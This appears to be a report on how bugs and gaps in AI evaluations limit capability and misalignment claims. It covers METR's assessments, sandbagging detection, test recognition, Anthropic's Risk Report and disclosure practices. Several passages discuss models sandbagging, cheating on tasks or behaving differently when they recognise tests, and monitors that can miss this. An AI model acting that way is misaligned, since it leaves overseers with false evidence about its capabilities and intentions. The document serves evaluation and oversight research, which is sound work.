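METR found the seven broken tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some tasks assumed tools that the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR calls this procedure highly biased because nobody looked for passes that should have been failures. For a rule-out claim, that bias is cautious. But METR removed the seven tasks instead of counting their failures as passes, so the estimate of 3 hours 28 minutes is not a worst case. METR also expected that removing other spurious failures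 would raise the estimate further.

For the projection, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates and current horizons. It assumed that OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use 60 days earlier, which brings every future level forward by 60 days. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the results and rounded up generously to 20 hours, because most other ways of extrapolating stayed below that.

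The projection appears to start from the standard estimate. If removing the broken tasks raised every projected horizon by the same proportion as the current one, the April figure would be about 17 hours. Also counting cheating as success would raise it to about 26 hours, past the ceiling. Counting cheating this way is an extreme assumption, and METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too low for either danger, so the conclusion might still hold. But METR does not say how much higher the horizon could go before the conclusion no longer held.

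The step from time horizon to risk relies on what a model with a 20-hour horizon could not do. It would still fail more than half of the tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours. METR argued that a tenfold speed-up would need almost complete automation of engineering, because in some areas a person takes more than a tenth of the original writing time to review and correct AI-written code. Agents had also done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

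Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would produce false fails that repairing the pipeline could not remove. METR looked for signs of sandbagging in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found none. Its AI monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. Only 31 of the 81 transcripts came from METR's research tasks. If those 31 were a random sample, finding no sandbagging at 79% recall would still be compatible with a sandbagging rate of about 12% on those tasks. METR drew no confident conclusion from so few transcripts.

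It relied partly on statements from OpenAI instead. For example, the company told METR that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR treated these statements as true for its assessment without verifying them. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the published report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

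METR dealt with another bug during this evaluation by starting again. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the model version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. It collected all the main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

### Four responses, and the bugs nobody has found

A known bug is also a reason to suspect others, since whatever let it into the pipeline may have let in more. Evaluators respond to this concern differently depending on whether they report a bounded result, repair the test, retire it or decline to give a number.

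METR gave a bounded result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because removing the broken tasks changed the estimate little compared with its confidence interval and did not affect the risk assessment. The objection is strongest here, because the bound covers only the faults that METR knew about. Evaluators can reply by reporting how much undiscovered error there could be before the claim failed. In the 1,000-run example with a ceiling of 17%, the claim holds with at most six more false fails. If the known bug had reached only 1% of the runs, the ceiling would be 13% and the claim would hold with up to 46 more. The known bug overturns neither claim, but an unknown bug would have to cause many more false fails to overturn the second.

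Buchanan and colleagues prefer to maintain a benchmark like any other software, expecting bugs and fixing them in later versions, as they did with Terminal-Bench 2.1. This suits a test that people will use for years. It helps less when someone has already made a decision from the old scores, because those scores still need a bound on the bug's effect or a repeat of the test. A repair can also introduce a new fault, as Li and colleagues found in their own audit.

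OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after judging about 30% of its tasks broken. This makes sense for a test on which leading models score 80%, because faults may account for much of the remaining difference between their scores. It would also be hard to use such a test to rule out a capability. A model that scored 12% could have a correct score of up to 42% if it was wrongly marked as failing every broken task. But a replacement has had less scrutiny than the test it replaces, so it may contain more undiscovered bugs. Retiring a test also leaves earlier claims without support until someone tests those models again.

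METR declined to treat any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust and relied on other evidence. This can help because separately built tests are unlikely to share a bug, but only if the tests really are separate. A trend line calculated from the same suite of tasks would have the suite's faults, and the same broken tool could affect two benchmarks run with one scaffold. Without a number, it is also harder for readers to see how close the model is to the threshold.

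A bounded result is usually the most useful of the four for a rule-out claim with plenty of room below the threshold. When there is little room, undiscovered bugs matter more than the known one, and the evaluator needs a repaired test or different evidence.

### When reviewers agree that risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many pieces of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

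In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore an estimate of the risk, not a bound on it.

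Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that a clean alignment assessment (a set of tests for harmful tendencies) is reassuring only if it has high recall. For that, the model must be unable to evade detection, and its training must not have made misbehaviour harder to detect without removing it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model is misaligned, and r the recall of the assessment. If an aligned model always gets a clean result, the probability of misalignment after a clean result is

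p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

A clean result lowers a prior probability of 10% to 1.1% if recall is 90%, but only to 5.3% if recall is 50% and to 8.2% if it is 20%. METR (2026) had already raised the issue of recall in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

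An outside review can also be too limited to find bugs. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Such reviewers can test the reasoning, but they can't search the code or transcripts for faults that Anthropic missed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

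METR had much more non-public data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The same evidence supported the claim about catastrophe but left open whether the models had crossed the lower threshold. METR had been more critical of the February edition, and wrote in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That conclusion could still have been right, even though the published argument for it was too weak.

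### How many old claims can anyone check?

A discovery made years after the tests can call a published claim into question. Bounding the damage then requires the original outputs and knowledge of how the evaluators turned them into a score. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct a published claim for each of the 124 eligible evaluations in one fixed version of Inspect Evals, a large public collection of evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software.

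They succeeded in 14 of the 124 cases, and the other 110 lacked something essential. Seven of those 110 belonged to a separate random sample. Among the remaining 103, the most common problems were evidence that nobody had tied to the claim (47), missing results for the models being compared (35) and missing records of a judge's decisions (9). In most cases the task and grading code was available, so anyone could rerun the evaluation, but the new outputs can't show whether the original claim followed from the original outputs.

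The census does not show that 110 claims were wrong, or even that their evidence is lost. Qin and Tong counted only evidence explicitly linked to the evaluation, and a maintainer may have more on a private disk. They also warn against generalizing their figures to other AI evaluations.

Where the evidence existed, results were recalculated under different documented readings of the scoring rules. On AgentDojo, which tests resistance to planted instructions, a bound can support one claim but not another. AgentDojo's figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

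| Reading of the same outcomes | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on the agent's ordinary task | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Claude is the most resistant model under both readings, but the other two swap ranks. Qin and Tong considered the second reading disputed and used it only in a wider sensitivity check. In three cases they chose for close study, 13 of 15 settled pairwise comparisons of systems held under this check. In the three cases from their random sample that they could complete, even the winner depended on the reading. An evaluator who needs only the winner may have a sound claim when the full ranking is unreliable, but has to check that for each benchmark.

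### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a bound only if the evaluator states what the defect was, which runs it could have affected, and in which direction it could have shifted the result. They also need to know which runs were checked, how the evaluator chose them, how many affected runs the search might have missed, the resulting range, and what was left unchecked. For the hacking test with 1,000 runs and 100 doubtful failures, the disclosure might look like this.

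| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Defect | The grader sometimes ran before the model's answer had finished saving |
| Reach | 100 failed runs, identified from times in the log |
| Direction | False fails only |
| Runs checked | 60 re-scored, of which 10 should have passed |
| How chosen | Every run in reach with a surviving answer file |
| Recall | The log search found all 59 planted cases, so recall is at least 95% (with 95% confidence) |
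| Resulting range | 13% to 17.6%, or about 11% to just under 20% with the margin for chance |
| Left unchecked | 40 runs without a surviving file, and the wording of the tasks |

The result here depends on the recall entry, and readers could not see this if the report left recall out. The ten corrected runs raise the score to 13%, and the 40 unresolved ones could raise it to 17%. The search may also have missed up to six affected runs, which would bring the ceiling to 17.6%. If the evaluator had planted only 30 cases and found them all, recall could still be as low as 90%. The allowance for missed runs would then be about 11, and the ceiling with its margin would exceed 20%.

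METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers much of the list. It describes the broken tasks, how many there were, the direction of their effect and how METR found them, and it gives the estimate without them. It also reports that the monitor that searched for cheating had 95% recall on known examples. It does not report how many failed runs people read or the recall of the search for broken tasks, so a reader can't tell how many more broken tasks there might be.

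*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is a broader proposal for what evaluation reports should include, based on a review of 25 papers and interviews with ten experts. It recommends that every report state its justifications, assumptions and limitations. The report should also cover who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the organisers selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For details of method, *Audit Cards* refers evaluators to the literature on each type of test. A statement about a defect would be one of those details, and would also belong under limitations.

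They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. Limitations averaged 1.30 and methods 1.15, but assumptions averaged only 0.56, access and resources 0.35, and selection and payment 0.15. These scores measure how fully a report describes the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. For example, a report that explains why nobody reviewed it scores 2 for review. Similarly, an honest disclosure of a bug could show that the bound is too weak to use.

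The two lists address different doubts. A precise range is less convincing if the evaluator had a reason to choose a favourable search, and independence can't make up for unknown recall. METR states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access and tokens from the companies. An audit card would record this kind of context.

Confidentiality can prevent full disclosure of either kind. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An evaluator who can't describe a defect could publish a similar table, so that readers at least know which part of the bound they have to take on trust.
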